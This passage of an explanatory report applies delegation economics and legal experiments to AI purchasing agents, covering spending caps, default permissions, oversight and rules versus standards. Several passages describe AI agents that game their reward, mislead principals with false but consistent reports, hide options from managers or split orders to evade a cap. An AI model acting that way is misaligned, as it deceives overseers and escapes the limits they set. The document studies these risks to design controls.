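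λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers the quality, or (1 − λ)w if it doesn't.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent follows the score instead of the principal's real goal. Whenever λ is above zero, the agent gives unmeasured qualities less weight relative to measured ones, and neglects them if its effort is limited.

Suppose the office cares equally about price and durability but evaluates only price, with r equal to w. Suppose also that the benefit from each grows with the square root of the effort the agent spends on it. Ideally the agent would divide its effort equally. This is what it does instead:

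| λ | Share of effort spent on durability | Value lost compared with an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |

Wang and Huang conclude that some distortion is inevitable whatever the training method. That seems right on their assumptions, but few offices would worry about a loss of 0.1%. The size of the loss depends on λ, which somebody has to measure by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

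They also argue that more tools make the problem worse. Each tool adds at least one thing that can go wrong, and each pair of tools that interact adds at least one more. If all the tools interact, an agent with a browser, an email account and a payment card has at least six things that can go wrong, and an agent with twenty tools has at least 210. Two checks per tool would cover all six in the first case, but only 40 of the 210 in the second. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share covered approaches zero as tools are added. But a small share of the things that can go wrong may account for most of the harm. If most of the office's possible losses go through the card, thorough checks on the card will prevent most of them.

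Effort on one task also has to take effort away from the others. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that multitask models allow for complements, where effort on one task reduces the effort another takes. An agent that reads product pages closely to compare prices per sheet will probably also notice that one of the papers is too thin.

### Who decides when no permission applies?

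The right to decide cases a contract doesn't cover is called a residual control right. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore showed that who holds this right affects what people do before any gap appears. Suppose a printer spends months adapting a press to one publisher's unusual paper. If the publisher owns the press, then when an unforeseen job comes up, it can threaten to take the press elsewhere unless the printer accepts a lower price. A printer who expects this "hold-up" will put less work into the press. On this theory, ownership should therefore go to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter more to their joint profit.

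Sometimes that means selling the business to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI, rewarding a system for the wider results of its work. A social network could reward its photo-tagging system for advertising revenue as well as accurate tags, and penalise it for bad publicity. But the network would need to measure everything it values, which is close to the original problem.

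When permissions leave a gap, several parties share control over what a purchasing agent does. Suppose an office's permissions cover vendors and prices but not data, and an approved vendor offers 5% off to customers who share their monthly staff numbers. As the principal, the office presumably has the right to decide, but it can't decide on an offer it never hears about. The developer has already influenced the outcome by training the model to be more or less careful with such information. The vendor runs the website, where it may have preselected "yes", and the agent chooses whether to accept.

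Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a distinction the economists Aghion and Tirole made between formal authority, which is the right to choose, and real authority, which is the capacity to put a choice into effect. Here the office has the formal authority, and the agent has most of the real authority. If the agent had to stop and ask about every case its permissions didn't cover, the office would have both, but the manager would have to spend time answering. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a willingness to ask might reveal how well a system's goals match its principal's, because a badly matched system loses more when it is overruled. But such a system could also ask often about trivial things and not ask about important ones.

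### Users against platforms

A website's owner can also try to keep AI agents out. Amazon tried to block the shopping assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. In March 2026 a US district court granted an order against Perplexity, citing "strong evidence" that the company had broken laws against unauthorised computer access, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

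An appeals court cancelled the order on August 4. The judges treated the assistant as a tool, so the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). Comet runs on the user's own machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back. The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling removed one way for Amazon to exclude agents, but it didn't give users a general right to send them, and Amazon can still set conditions in its terms of service.

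*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models what would happen if account holders had a "delegation right" to authorise software to use their accounts for them. An account holder could withdraw the authorisation at any time, the account would remain hers, and the software could do only what she could do herself.

The model has three parties: a user, a company that provides an AI agent, and a platform. Each first makes an investment. The user sets up workflows, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform improves its infrastructure and security. They then bargain over the gains, and each receives its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds across every order in which the three could join.

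An invented example shows why control matters. Suppose the user, provider and platform together create $60 of value, the user and platform alone create $24, and the provider and platform alone create $12. The user and provider alone create nothing if the platform can block the agent, but $18 if the user has a delegation right that lets them proceed without the platform's cooperation.

| Who controls delegated use | User's share | Provider's share | Platform's share |
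|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | $20 | $14 | $26 |
| User | $23 | $17 | $20 |

The total is the same in both rows, but under user control, better workflows and a better agent also raise the $18. This strengthens the bargaining position of the user and the provider, so they have more reason to invest. Under platform control, they are in the same position as the printer and invest less.

User control leaves a safety problem, because a careless agent can harm the platform and other people. In the model, the provider receives only a third of the direct benefit from reducing risk. If a $10 precaution would prevent $20 of harm, the provider would gain about $6.67, so the direct benefit alone wouldn't justify paying for it.

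Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation" as a compromise. An agent that keeps risk below a published threshold gets protected access, and the platform may refuse agents that don't. To qualify, a provider might have to show that users can revoke access, that the agent keeps logs, and that it collects only the data it needs. An agent certified to compare products would not be certified to pay for them. A lax threshold leaves too much risk, while a very strict one costs so much to meet that providers don't seek certification, and the platform controls access again.

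In Zhang and Xu's main simulation, certified delegation does best, user control comes second and platform control last. The parameters are illustrative, so only the order matters, and even that depends on what the model includes. In the basic version, the platform's veto changes the bargaining but doesn't directly reduce risk. When Zhang and Xu map the conditions in which platform control beats user control, they raise the baseline risk and assume that under user control only 15% of the provider's investment goes into security. Anyone who thinks platforms block agents mainly for good security reasons will find the basic version unfair to platforms.

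Much also depends on who issues the certificates. A platform knows its own systems best, but it may want to exclude a competitor, as Perplexity accused Amazon of doing. Governments may be too slow. Zhang and Xu favour independent auditors under public oversight where the platform competes with the agents. The certificate's requirements will also have gaps, so Zhang and Xu propose updating the requirements regularly and letting a platform suspend a certified agent once the platform has documented a breach.

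### Two defaults for the gaps

A principal can settle uncovered cases in advance by setting a default. Under "forbidden unless allowed", the agent may do only what it has explicit permission to do, which is the usual way to apply least privilege. Under "allowed unless forbidden", it may do anything not explicitly prohibited.

Omissions cause a different kind of error under each default. Under the first, if the office forgets to list batteries, the agent won't buy them even when the smoke alarm needs new ones, so the limits are over-inclusive. Under the second, if the office forgets to prohibit sharing staff numbers, the agent may share them in exchange for 5% off toner, so the limits are under-inclusive.

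Suppose the agent meets 100 cases that its list of permissions doesn't cover. Of these, 95 are harmless and worth $4 each to the office, and five are harmful. Forbidding all 100 loses the office $380. Allowing all 100 is better only if the average harmful case costs less than $76. An unwanted box of pens costs less than that, and a three-year coffee contract costs far more. The office might therefore sensibly allow small purchases that it can return, and forbid new contracts and disclosures of data unless they are on the list.

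The errors also differ in how easily people notice them. When the agent refuses to buy batteries, somebody complains and the manager adds batteries to the list. When the agent shares the staff numbers, the office may never find out. The difference grows when the agent gets a new tool. If the office connects it to the calendar, "forbidden unless allowed" permits nothing until somebody lists an action, while "allowed unless forbidden" permits every use that nobody has thought to prohibit, including uses that combine the calendar with email and the card.

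Neither default helps when the list covers a case but gives the wrong result. The bankrupt vendor's name is still on the approved list, so even the strict default lets the agent order from the stranger who bought the name. The agent would catch this only if it considered what the list was for, as a human buyer probably would.

### No wages to lose

The worker who walks around the vase has reasons that an AI agent lacks. If she breaks it, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or find it harder to get another. An AI agent earns no wages and doesn't need a reference. If implied terms are effective because of these threats, an agent could predict the terms perfectly and still ignore them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that external penalties "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context".

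An AI agent may not need to be threatened as much as a human agent. A human has interests of her own, and her principal has to pay or pressure her to put them aside, while an AI system's designers choose its goal. But if the reward they wrote differs from what they wanted, the system can earn a high reward at their expense, which creates a conflict of interest.

People also avoid wrongdoing because they would feel guilty or ashamed, even if nobody found out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think an AI system could be trained to do something similar, by counting it as a loss whenever it predicts that a community would judge an action wrongful. They cite research in which children between two and three understood that rules can depend on context. But the multitask result applies to this training too. If evaluators penalise only the violations they notice, the system may learn to avoid those but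 not the others.

The penalties can instead fall on people and companies that have something to lose. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, considers laws that would make the user or the developer liable for what an agent does. People who suffer a loss must be able to find whoever is liable, so she proposes that every AI agent be registered to an accountable person or business. If anyone dealing with an agent had to check its registration, revoking the registration would work as an off-switch, because nobody could lawfully deal with the agent and it would be worth little to its owner. Hadfield thinks the law may eventually let AI agents own property and be sued directly, which would give them assets to lose.

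These sanctions give developers and deployers (the businesses that put agents to work) a reason to train and restrict their agents well. But they affect the agent only through those businesses, and only when somebody detects the harm and thinks it worth pursuing. An office that receives $480 worth of unwanted desk fans is unlikely to sue anyone, so for losses of that size it has to rely on the agent's training and on the office's own limits and checks.

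## How wide a choice should an agent have if it knows more but may want something else?

The economic theory of delegation studies a principal who can't pay an agent for good choices or fine it for bad ones. The principal can only choose the delegation set, which is the set of options the agent may choose from, and the agent then takes the option it prefers. An office with an AI purchasing agent is in this position, since it has no wages to withhold but can decide which orders the agent is able to place. The agent knows more than the principal about the case at hand but wants something slightly different, so removing options tends to prevent good choices as well as bad ones.

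### The best spending limit

Suppose the finance manager is reconsidering the $500 limit on orders. The right amount to spend on an order could be anything from nothing to $1,000, and every amount is equally likely. The agent finds out the right amount by checking the cupboard and the vendors' prices, which the manager has no time to do. But it prefers to spend $100 more than that, perhaps because its developer penalised shortages more heavily than waste. Economists call this $100 the agent's bias. (For an AI agent, "prefers" need only mean that it would spend that amount if nothing stopped it.)

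*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) traces this benchmark case to Bengt Holmström. The right amount to spend, in thousands of dollars, is θ, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent prefers to spend θ + b, where b is 0.1. The office's loss from spending an amount a is (a − θ)², so an order that is $200 off is four times as bad as one that is $100 off.

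If the manager sets a cap c, the agent spends θ + b whenever that is below the cap, and otherwise spends c. The loss is b² on each order below the cap and (c − θ)² on the rest. Averaging over all values of θ gives

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with the integral running from c − b to 1

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3

As the cap rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The b² term comes from orders for which the cap is too high, so raising it adds to the overspending. The (1 − c)² term comes from orders for which the cap is too low. The two effects balance when c = 1 − b, which gives an expected loss of b² − (4/3)b³.

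The best cap for the office is therefore $900. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the condition that the best cap equals the average right amount among the orders that reach it. Here, orders reach the $900 cap when the right amount is between $800 and $1,000, and those amounts average $900.

The formula holds for biases up to 0.5. At a bias of 0.5 or more, the agent would spend up to the cap on every order, so the manager might as well fix every order at $500. Doing so loses 1/12 on average, because it makes no use of what the agent knows. Giving the agent full freedom loses b².

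| Bias | Best cap | Loss with best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with one fixed amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (b = 0.1) | $900 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| $300 (b = 0.3) | $700 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

When the bias is $100, giving the agent full freedom removes 88% of the loss from a fixed amount, and adding the cap reduces the remaining loss by only 13%. Full freedom becomes worse than a fixed amount once the bias exceeds about $289, so the cap matters much more at $300. A badly chosen cap can be worse than no cap. On these assumptions, the office's existing $500 limit gives a loss of 0.046 when the bias is $100, more than four times the loss under full freedom.

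Accounts differ on who proved that no other delegation set does better than a cap here. Ball and Gao credit Holmström. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, write that Holmström considered only unbroken ranges of options, and that Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, solved the case where every amount is equally likely. The result doesn't depend much on that assumption. In the published version of their paper, Alonso and Matouschek (2007) find that a cap is best for any smooth distribution if the bias is small. In *Optimal delegation* (2008), they similarly show that an unbroken range is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

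### Leaving out the middle options

When only a few amounts could be right, allowing just those amounts can work better than setting a cap. Suppose the copier breaks and needs either a $100 repair or a $900 replacement, and the agent would like to spend $200 more than whichever is right. Under a $900 cap, it buys a $300 service package when the $100 repair would have been enough. If the manager allows only $100 and $900, the agent chooses the repair, because $100 is closer than $900 to the $300 it prefers. When the copier needs replacing, it spends $900. Both choices are right, even though the agent's bias is twice as large as before.

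Anesi and Seidmann find that the best delegation set often excludes intermediate options when the number of possible cases is finite. They compare this to a judge's instructions to a jury. Jurors who are unsure about murder may be tempted to compromise on manslaughter, so the judge tells them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. As the number of cases grows, the best set approaches Holmström's unbroken range. A short menu therefore suits the copier, while a cap suits an order that could reasonably be any size.

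A gap in the permitted options can also give the agent a reason to gather information. The standard case assumes that the agent already knows the right amount, but in Ball and Gao's model it has to make an effort to learn it. A purchasing agent that hasn't checked would favour spending $600, which is the average right amount plus its bias. If the manager forbids amounts near $600, an agent that hasn't checked must choose an amount it expects to be too low or too high, so checking becomes more worthwhile. Ball and Gao find that a cap combined with such a gap is best when the bias is small enough. Depending on how much effort learning takes, the principal can even do better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one, because a gap around the biased agent's favourite amount harms the principal less.

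An office can probably make software check prices more simply by requiring a record of the comparison with each order. Ball and Gao's principal can't observe effort at all, whereas the office can look at a log of the pages the agent opened. But the office can't tell from the log whether the agent used those pages well.

### A limit that the manager keeps to

A manager who knows about the $100 bias can't reliably correct for it by cutting $100 from each request, because an agent that expects the cut will ask for more. If the right amount is $400, the agent wants to spend $500, so it will ask for $600. The manager will then have to guess how much to cut.

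Alonso and Matouschek start from a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which the principal does not commit to how it will use the agent's reports. With a bias of $100, the most the agent can credibly communicate is whether the right amount is below or above $300. The manager then spends the average of the reported range, which is $150 for the lower one and $650 for the upper. An agent that knows the right amount is exactly $300 would like to spend $400, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport. The expected loss is about 0.031, three times the loss from giving the agent full freedom.

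The manager therefore does better by accepting every order under the cap, even one that is obviously $100 too large. Alonso and Matouschek call this threshold delegation. The principal approves proposals up to a certain size and makes the larger decisions alone. They note that firms often let division managers approve investments in this way. They also quote the phrase that delegated decision rights are "loaned, not owned", because the owner of a firm can always overrule an employee afterwards. In their model, the owner holds back because overruling one employee would lead later employees to share less information.

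Software can enforce the cap automatically, which makes the cap easier for the agent to rely on, but the manager still has to resist cutting orders below it. It is less clear that an AI agent would respond to such cuts by inflating its requests. An agent with no memory of earlier orders may not know that the manager cuts them. But an agent that reads the manager's past decisions to learn what "a fair price" means could also learn to ask for more.

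### Mistakes at the limit

So far the agent has always known the right amount and deliberately spent more. It could also order the wrong amount by mistake, by misreading a quantity or confusing a box with a pallet. The error exposure of a permission is the expected loss from the mistakes and overreach it makes possible. A higher cap increases error exposure because it allows larger mistaken orders.

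The standard case can include a simple version of this. Suppose that on a share ε of orders, the agent spends the full amount of the cap by mistake, whatever the right amount is. The expected loss becomes

(1 − ε)L(c) + ε[c³ + (1 − c)³]/3

and the best cap satisfies

(1 − c)² = (1 − ε)b² + εc²

With a bias of 0.1 and mistakes on 5% of orders, the best cap falls from $900 to about $800. If the manager kept the $900 cap, mistakes would cause about 60% of the expected loss. Lowering the cap to $800 reduces the total expected loss from 0.0204 to 0.0182.

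| Orders on which the agent mistakenly spends up to the cap | Best cap with a $100 bias | Best cap with no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $900 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $870 | $910 |
| 5% | $800 | $820 |
| 10% | $750 | $760 |

An agent with no bias still needs a cap if it makes mistakes, and as mistakes become more common, an agent's bias has less effect on where the cap should be. If the agent errs on 5% of orders, removing its bias completely would justify raising the cap by only about $20. An office with such an agent should probably work on reducing the mistakes first.

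The same equation covers the more worrying possibility that the agent always wants to spend as much as it can. A 5% chance of this has the same effect on the cap as a 5% chance of a mistake. The manager can therefore set the cap without knowing whether a maximum order was an accident or the result of badly chosen training goals, though the explanation matters for deciding whether to keep using the agent.

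It is pessimistic to assume that a mistaken agent spends exactly the cap, because many mistakes would be smaller. If a mistaken agent spent a random amount below the cap, the cap would not need to fall as far. A gap in the middle of the permitted range encourages an agent to check prices, but it doesn't help if the agent has checked them and misread them. Semenov (2012), in *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, finds that such gaps are useful when the bias is small or medium and the agent may lack information. That finding applies to an agent that acts on its average estimate when it knows nothing more, not to one that is confidently wrong.

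### What a signature controls

The manager could also ask to approve every order. The office would then keep formal authority, but Aghion and Tirole (1997) argue in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* that whoever has the information has real authority over a decision. A principal who knows little about a proposal will usually approve it, because choosing something else blindly could turn out worse.

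Their model shows how little the right to overrule may change. Let E be the probability that the manager knows enough to judge an order, e the probability that the agent does, and α the probability that they prefer the same option. The manager's formal authority affects the outcome only when both are informed and they disagree, which happens with probability

E × e × (1 − α)

Suppose the manager looks closely at one order in ten, the agent is informed about nine in ten, and the two would disagree about one in five. The manager's right to overrule the agent then changes 1.8% of orders. On 81% of orders, the manager signs the agent's proposal without knowing enough to judge it. Someone who saw only the signatures would think the manager made every decision.

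Aghion and Tirole list conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including urgent decisions and an overloaded superior. AI agents can easily create both. If the office adds agents for travel, invoices and repairs, the same manager has less time for each agent, and E falls. A central question in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) is how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

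An agent gains further control when it selects the options. Suppose it searches two hundred chairs and presents three, priced at $320, $380 and $450, and the manager picks the one in the middle. The agent had already decided that the office would spend more than $300. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and frames the tradeoffs can acquire real authority even if managers keep final approval. *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness*, by Auster and Pavoni, gives conditions under which an agent gains by leaving its principal unaware of relevant options. The manager could look at a few of the rejected chairs each month, which would take much less time than repeating the search.

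The developer of the language model also has some influence. In scenario-based experiments, Park compared Meta's Llama model before and after the training that aligns it with its developer's values. The aligned version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it legitimate reasons to. A finance manager's new instructions may therefore hardly change some recommendations.

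Aghion and Tirole also give reasons for handing over formal authority deliberately, and two of these are weaker for AI agents. The first is that delegation makes an employee work harder, because she has less reason to research a proposal if her boss may overrule her. How hard an AI agent searches probably depends more on its training and on how much computing time the office pays for. The second is that people value control over their own work and may accept lower wages in return, which doesn't help an office that pays its agent no wages. The agent's information and the manager's scarce time are still good reasons to delegate routine purchases, which Aghion and Tirole mention among the decisions that firms very often leave to their divisions.

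### An unknown bias

The standard case assumes that the manager knows the agent's bias exactly. In practice the manager might have only a rough idea of it, and the best single cap then becomes

c = 1 − √(average of b²)

Suppose the agent is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of $400. If the bias were certain to be $200, the average of the two, the best cap would be $800. But squaring gives the larger bias more weight, so the best cap is about $720. Uncertainty about the bias is therefore a reason to lower the cap, even if the manager's best guess about its size stays the same.

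*Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that a single cap is best for a principal who doesn't know the agent's bias if large errors are sufficiently worse than small ones. Otherwise the principal does better by letting agents choose between a cap and a set that allows more extreme actions but has a gap in the middle, because agents with different biases will choose differently. A thousand copies of one language model might all choose the same way, but the choice would still reveal something about that model.

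The bias may also vary by task. If the agent overspends by $20 on paper and $300 on furniture, the best caps are $980 and $700. With equal numbers of orders, the best single cap would be about $790, which is too low for paper and too high for furniture. To set separate caps, the office has to examine past orders in each category, because good results on paper orders are little evidence of how well the agent buys furniture.

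The office might also consider linking the categories through an overall budget. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) find conditions under which linking decisions gains nothing for a principal who doesn't know how often each case arises and wants the best worst-case guarantee. Earlier work that they cite found that linking can help a principal who does know how needs are distributed, because more freedom on one decision can be balanced by restraint on another. On the worst-case criterion, the $900 cap is no better than full freedom, because both could lose b² on every order if all the orders were small. The best arrangement in their model may instead respond to larger requests with a lottery over amounts, which few offices would want to use for buying chairs.

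A misaligned AI agent might also mislead its principal deliberately. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a designer who knows that 40% of patients need a treatment. The designer gives an AI system another fact about each patient, which splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how that fact relates to the need for treatment. Suppose everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. An aligned system would report this, but a misaligned one could report that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the false report matches the known total, and checking it against existing records doesn't expose the lie. The designer then treats everyone in the larger group, 60% of all patients, although none of them need it.

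Fudenberg and Liang's designer can limit the harm by restricting how many cases the system influences. If 25% of patients need treatment and the system receives only a fact that separates 1% of all patients from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most 1% and help at most 1%. The office could similarly let a new agent buy only coffee. This limits the harm without anyone having to measure the agent's bias, provided its tools prevent it from buying anything else.

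Delegating to an AI agent can still be reasonable despite this uncertainty. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) distinguishes trusting an agent with every possible decision from trusting it with a particular kind. Trusting it with every decision requires any difference in values to be very small and complete trust in the agent's beliefs, while trusting it with one kind can be reasonable with much less. An office may do well to let an agent buy its chairs even if the agent overspends by $100, without also letting it choose a pension provider.

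### Shared mistakes and permanent losses

The calculation with 5% mistakes averages over orders, so it gives the same answer whether the mistakes are scattered or come together. If the agent places 80 orders a month and its mistakes are independent, about four orders go wrong in a typical month. If the mistakes come from one misunderstanding that affects every order, all 80 orders may go wrong in one month out of twenty and none in the others. At an $800 cap, that one month could cost $64,000 before anyone notices. The office can reduce this risk with a monthly limit on total spending. McGovern and colleagues' result isn't an argument against such a limit, because it assumes that losses from separate decisions add up, and so leaves out the further harm if the combined losses use up the office's cash.

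A mistake can be more serious when many offices use copies of the same agent, because every copy may make it. A thousand human buyers will probably misread a confusing vendor page in different ways, and some will read it correctly, but a thousand copies of one agent might all order the wrong toner in the same week. A cap that each office sets separately isn't designed to limit the combined loss, which may matter more to the developer or an insurer than to any one office.

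The squared loss in the standard case treats spending $100 too much and spending $100 too little as equally bad. For many purchases, the office can correct either error by returning the goods or ordering more. If overspending is instead k times as bad as underspending by the same amount, the best cap becomes 1 − b√k. With a $100 bias and k equal to 4, the cap falls from $900 to $800. The cap should therefore be lower for purchases the office can't return.

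Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without prior approval and the principal may reverse the decision later at some cost. If returning an order costs $30, the manager will reverse only mistakes that cost more than $30, and the agent can keep working in the meantime. This fails when reversal is impossible, as when the agent has sent the staff list to a stranger. Tomašev and colleagues say that irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an external email, need stricter controls than drafting an email. The office has to judge such actions beforehand, even if this takes more of the manager's time.

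### When the agent can do more

The delegation model takes the available options as fixed. But a language model's developer may release a new version every few months, and each version may be able to do more with the same tools than the last. Suppose the office permits its agent to "use the browser to order supplies" when the agent can only fill in simple order forms. The next version can negotiate with vendors by chat, open a trade account on credit and split a $1,600 order into two orders of $800. The delegation set is now much larger, even though the permission's wording and the $800 cap haven't changed.

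Greater ability can also make delegation more worthwhile. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* finds that a capable but misaligned agent can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one with less reach, because it can take on problems that the other can't. An agent that overspends by $100 but finds suppliers who charge $300 less still saves the office $200. That saving may not justify using the agent if the same ability lets it commit the office to debts that the manager never considered. The office should therefore test each new version under the existing permissions, and check whether it splits orders to get around the cap, before giving it the payment card.

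## What happens when people are given rules, standards or discretion?

In economic models of delegation, an agent picks the permitted option it likes best and can't pick any other. People can misread, bend or ignore written limits, so researchers have measured what judges, online workers and officials do when given a rule, a standard or discretion.

### Sixty-one judges and a car accident

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) tested whether rules constrain judges more than standards do. They gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a hypothetical lawsuit. A passenger had been severely injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court had put her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska doesn't cap them.

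Some judges worked under a Wyoming rule, which selects the law of the state where the accident happened. The others worked under a South Dakota standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann chose the materials so that this should be the state where both friends lived. The experiment varied which of the two states the accident happened in, and the friends always lived in the other. It also varied whether the passenger or the driver was more likeable, for example by making one of them a paramedic or a drug dealer.

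The judges followed the law 52% of the time, according to Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, who later gave the same case to a language model. With two states to choose from, a coin would have done about as well. The percentages that Posner and Saran report for each version of the case correspond to these numbers of judges:

| Judges who followed the law | When it required the cap | When it required full damages |
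|---|---|---|
| Under the rule | 3 of 5 | 7 of 8 |
| Under the standard | 6 of 23 | 16 of 25 |

In total, 10 of 13 judges followed the rule (77%) and 22 of 48 followed the standard (46%). With so few judges given the rule, a couple of decisions could change this difference a lot. If two of the 10 who followed the rule had decided the other way, the figure would have been 62%. In a 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann called the evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do "stronger" than the evidence that the law matters at all. In the published version, they reported "at best weak evidence" for either.

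The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. Only 9 of 28 applied it when the law required it, while 23 of 33 awarded full damages when the law required that. Posner and Saran call this cap aversion, and note that fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar caps. A judge who wants to avoid the cap has to break the rule to do so, but under the standard she can persuade herself that the state where the accident happened has the most significant relationship to it. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that every departure from the expected answer was an error.

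The rule and the standard also differed in content, since the rule favoured the place of the accident and the standard favoured the shared home. In a summary included in Lutzi's (2023) blog post, also titled *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann report that judges given the standard tended to decide by the place of the accident anyway. Judges may find that answer more natural. An experiment that also included a rule favouring the shared home could tell the two explanations apart.

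The likeable party did no better than the other. But an earlier experiment, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), found the opposite in a war crimes appeal. A weak precedent had no detectable effect on judges, while irrelevant facts about the defendant changed the rate at which they upheld the decision under appeal by 45%. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned those facts. This is probably a concern for anyone who checks how a standard is working by reading the explanations.

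*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports the same experiment on 31 federal judges and 91 law students. The students followed the law and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the reverse. This is a reason to be cautious about the many experiments on rules that use students or online workers.

How people are told to read a rule can also affect their decisions. Ori Katz, a legal scholar at Bar Ilan University, tested 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. Sympathy swayed them less when they had to follow the plain meaning of a law than when they had to consider the legislature's intention or policy. Staff who are asked to think about what a vendor list is for might avoid ordering from the stranger who bought a bankrupt vendor's name, but Katz's evidence suggests they might also be more likely to favour a vendor they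 like.

### A yellow light

People can exploit unclear cases even when a rule is clearly worded. In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms* (2023), Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema ran experiments with 3,226 American online workers. In the main task, 1,620 of them moved a circle past a traffic light to a finish line. They started with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost one each second until they finished. The rule in the instructions was to wait for green, and everyone knew that nobody would punish violations.

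Among participants whose light went straight from red to green after 12 seconds, 58% waited for green. Among those whose light turned yellow after 9 seconds and green after 12, only 39% did. The whole drop came from people who moved while the light was yellow. They gained at most three seconds, or 15 pence, and the rule forbade moving on yellow as clearly as on red.

Molleman and colleagues also showed some participants what an earlier participant had done. Without the yellow light, 47% waited after watching someone drive straight through the red, and 39% waited after watching someone wait nine seconds and then go. Watching someone obey raised the figure only slightly, to 64%. When participants saw someone leave after nine seconds, adding the yellow light made almost no further difference. Many people seem to follow a costly rule until they have an excuse not to, and a second excuse adds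 little. However, at least 31% waited in every version.

A second group of participants rated how socially acceptable each choice was, and they disapproved less of moving early when the light was yellow. Vagueness may therefore weaken a limit by making violations look less bad as well as harder to identify.

Vague wording doesn't always reduce compliance. In *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, Feldman and Harel (2008) found that people complied about equally with a rule and a standard until they were also told about social norms. Whether office staff obey an instruction to "spend reasonably" may depend a good deal on what they think their colleagues spend.

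Detailed instructions can also help people who have no wish to cheat. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018) asked participants to edit a document. Some got general instructions and others got detailed ones. The experiment also varied whether the instructions appealed to good faith and whether anyone would monitor the work. People edited better with the detailed instructions. This seems to be because the details taught them what good editing looks like, so an experienced editor might gain much less.

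Another weakness is that an arbitrary number, which psychologists call an anchor, can change what people think a standard requires. Feldman, Schurr and Teichman (2016), in *Anchoring Legal Standards*, showed people anchors and then asked them to interpret vague norms from tort, corporate and copyright law. The anchors shifted the interpretations of experienced lawyers as well as students, even when participants only had to answer yes or no. Seeing a crossed-out "list price" of $900 on a chair may well make a finance manager readier to call $500 fair, but it would not change a $400 ceiling written last month.

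### Montana's speed limit

Montana has used a standard to regulate driving speed. Its drivers had to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed from 1955 until the national 55-mph limit of 1974, according to local radio station KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*. When the national limit ended in December 1995, Montana returned to the standard for daytime driving and used a numerical limit at night. The statute required drivers to consider the traffic, their brakes, the weight of the vehicle, the slope, width and surface of the road, and the view ahead, but didn't specify how much each factor should count.

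One Sunday morning in March 1996, Rudy Stanko overtook a highway patrol officer on a nearly empty road and then drove at a steady 85 mph for about eight miles, with the officer behind him. The road was dry, his sports car was nearly new, and Stanko testified that he took extra care because he knew the officer was following. The officer ticketed him because the road was narrow and hilly and had no shoulders, but didn't say what speed would have been safe. Two juries convicted Stanko, and he appealed.

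In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court asked the state's attorney general what speed was lawful. "I cannot give you a number," he replied. The judges asked whether the lawful speed on a clear, dry interstate depended on which of the state's 190 patrol officers was on duty. He said it depended on the conditions and, ultimately, on an officer's discretion. The court struck down the speed provision as too vague by four votes to three, because drivers couldn't know when they were committing an offence and the legislature had left police officers, judges and juries to make basic policy one case at a time.

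The court also pointed out that the safe speed on a hilly road depends on sight distances and stopping distances. Highway engineers normally calculate these and put up a sign. Under the standard, every driver had to repeat the calculation without the engineer's training. Kaplow's argument about the cost of information applies here, and some drivers couldn't have worked out the answer even with reasonable effort.

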